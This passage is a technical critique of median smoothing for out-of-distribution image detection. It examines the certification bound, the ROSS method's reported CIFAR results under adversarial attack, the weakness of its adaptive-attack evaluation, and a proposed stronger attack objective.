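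$$q(x+\delta) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Let t be the Φ(ε/σ) percentile of the original image's noisy scores. Then q(x) is at least Φ(ε/σ), so the right-hand side is at least Φ(0), or one half. This means at least half of the attacked image's noisy copies score t or less, so their median score can't exceed t.

With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, Φ(1) is 0.84, so the attacked image's median score can't exceed the 84th percentile of the original image's noisy scores. If that percentile is below the detector's threshold, no change of size ε or less can get the image accepted.

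But a Euclidean length of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, is less than half a brightness level per pixel value. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, and Φ(17.4) differs from 1 by roughly one part in $10^{67}$. The upper bound on the median is then practically the highest score that any noisy copy could produce, so it rules out almost nothing.

The detector also has to estimate the percentile from a sample. With 25 noisy copies, the highest score is above the true 84th percentile 98.7% of the time, so the detector can use it as the bound for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.2, the bound needs the 97.7th percentile, and the highest of 25 scores exceeds that only 44% of the time. Reaching 99.9% confidence would take about 300 copies at ε = 0.2 and more than 200,000 at ε = 0.4.

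The bound depends only on the ratio of ε to σ, so more noise would strengthen it. But getting back to the 84th percentile at 8/255 would require a σ of 1.74, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that much noise would leave hardly anything of the image.

### ROSS

Median smoothing may still help in practice where the proof runs out. ROSS, which Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio propose in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, applies it to existing scores such as fDBD without retraining the network. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image with σ = 0.1 and computes two quantities from their scores. One is the median, m. The other is the median absolute deviation, v, which measures how much the scores vary from copy to copy. The final score is

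$$\min(S_{95},\,m) + \max(0,\,m - S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{v}\right)$$

where $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed and λ is 0.05.

Suppose $S_{95}$ is 10. An image with a median of 8 scores 8, whatever the value of v. An image with a median of 12 scores 13 if v is 0.1, and 22 if v is 0.01. The bonus for a low v is based on the idea that scores should be steady around familiar images and erratic around unfamiliar ones.

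The bonus never moves an image across $S_{95}$. A detector that uses $S_{95}$ as its threshold therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses the median alone, and any protection it has against attacks comes from the median. But Stoica and colleagues report a lower FPR95 for ROSS than for the median with the GEN score on CIFAR-10 (45.8% against 53.8% on clean images), so the threshold in that test was presumably somewhat higher than $S_{95}$.

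The reasoning behind the bonus doesn't always hold either. Scoring images by stability alone, again with GEN, gave an AUROC of 34% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 38% with ImageNet. Both are well below 50%, so unfamiliar images usually had steadier scores than familiar ones. For fDBD on CIFAR-10, clean AUROC was 86.8% with the median alone and 86.6% with ROSS. There are no results for the median alone under attack, so the bonus's contribution to robustness is unknown.

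Under an OOD→ID attack, the improvement over plain fDBD is large. The table gives results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Budget | fDBD AUROC | ROSS AUROC | fDBD FPR95 | ROSS FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.51% | 81.02% | 78.99% | 51.05% |
| 4/255 | 43.52% | 74.58% | 96.00% | 60.51% |
| 8/255 | 17.86% | 58.81% | 99.64% | 81.99% |

Even if the results are taken at face value, a detector with the usual threshold accepts 82% of images attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 11.02% to 44.72%, which is still worse than chance.

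The amount of noise determines how much clean performance the defender gives up. These are the AUROCs for the GEN version of ROSS on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 55.65% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 66.65% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 71.62% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 57.21% | 50.46% |

Smoothing at 0.1 lowers performance on clean images by more than 6 points compared with the lightest smoothing. At 0.25, the attack makes little difference because the detector already performs close to chance. A graphics card processes the 25 copies together, so scoring an image takes only about 1.2 times as long.

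### Would a better attack break ROSS?

The attack in these tests searched for an image x + δ with a high fDBD score by following the gradient of that base score, not of ROSS. ROSS uses only the scores of noisy copies of the image, which are typically about 5.5 away from it, more than three times the largest distance the attacker can move an image. The attack could easily find a narrow peak in the base score that disappears when the detector adds noise.

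An attacker who knows about the noise would try to raise the score over the whole cloud. The standard way to do this is expectation over transformation, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends against randomised defences. At each step, the attacker draws N noise samples $g_i$ and follows the average gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x+g)\big] \approx \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\,s(x+g_i)$$

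The same technique finished off the earlier detector that compared an image's logits with and without noise.

Stoica and colleagues ran such an attack on ROSS, with N = 5 and a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They argue that gradients of the base score are precise while averaged gradients are noisy, and that smoothing doesn't mask gradients because the median is a statistical property of the score's landscape. They also say that gradient-free attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS within a budget of 8/255, but they give no figures.

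Part of this reply is sound. Smoothing does limit what an attacker can do, as the median bound proves for very small changes. ROSS also doesn't break the gradients of the underlying score, which the attacker can still compute at every noisy copy. Using 100 copies instead of 25 changed the GEN version's AUROC at 8/255 by less than half a point, so the result isn't due to chance in the sampled noise.

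The failed adaptive attack is poor evidence, though. The image found by the ordinary attack is within the budget, so the best image for fooling ROSS must be at least as good for the attacker. If an attack on ROSS itself ends up with a worse image, its search has failed. The cause may be gradient masking or just a noisy estimate of the gradient. Five samples are very few. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), attacks on randomised classifiers typically use 10 to 30, and its own defence needed about 150 for a stable evaluation. Going from 5 samples to 150 would reduce the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 5.5.

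Stoica and colleagues also cite *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, for the claim that averaging has no advantage unless σ is at least 0.5. But that paper mainly finds that most randomised defences have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, so attacking them doesn't require averaging. If ROSS does withstand ordinary PGD, this argument for skipping the stronger attack doesn't apply to it.

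Other randomised defences have had similar problems. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examines defences that randomly transform the image, one of which had been reported to achieve 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. It warns that evaluations of these defences can be misleading when the attack lacks usable gradients through the whole system.

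A more decisive test would attack the median directly. The attacker needs slightly more than half of the noisy copies to score above the threshold, so there is no benefit in raising copies that are already well above it. A suitable objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big(s(x+\delta+g_i)-S_{95},\;\kappa\big)$$

where κ is a small margin. The attack should draw at least 150 new noise samples at each step and run for several hundred steps. One run should start from the image that the ordinary attack found, and the attacker should keep whichever image does better on fresh noise, so that the result can't be much weaker than the ordinary attack. A second version could match the average features of the noisy copies to those of an accepted image, in case the gradients of fDBD are unreliable.

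If the search works, doubling N or the number of steps should make little difference, and the detector should accept nearly every image when the budget is very large. If ROSS's AUROC stayed near 58.81% at 8/255 under this attack, the case for median smoothing would be much stronger, though still without a proof at that budget. If it fell towards fDBD's 17.86%, most of the reported gain would have come from attacking the wrong score.
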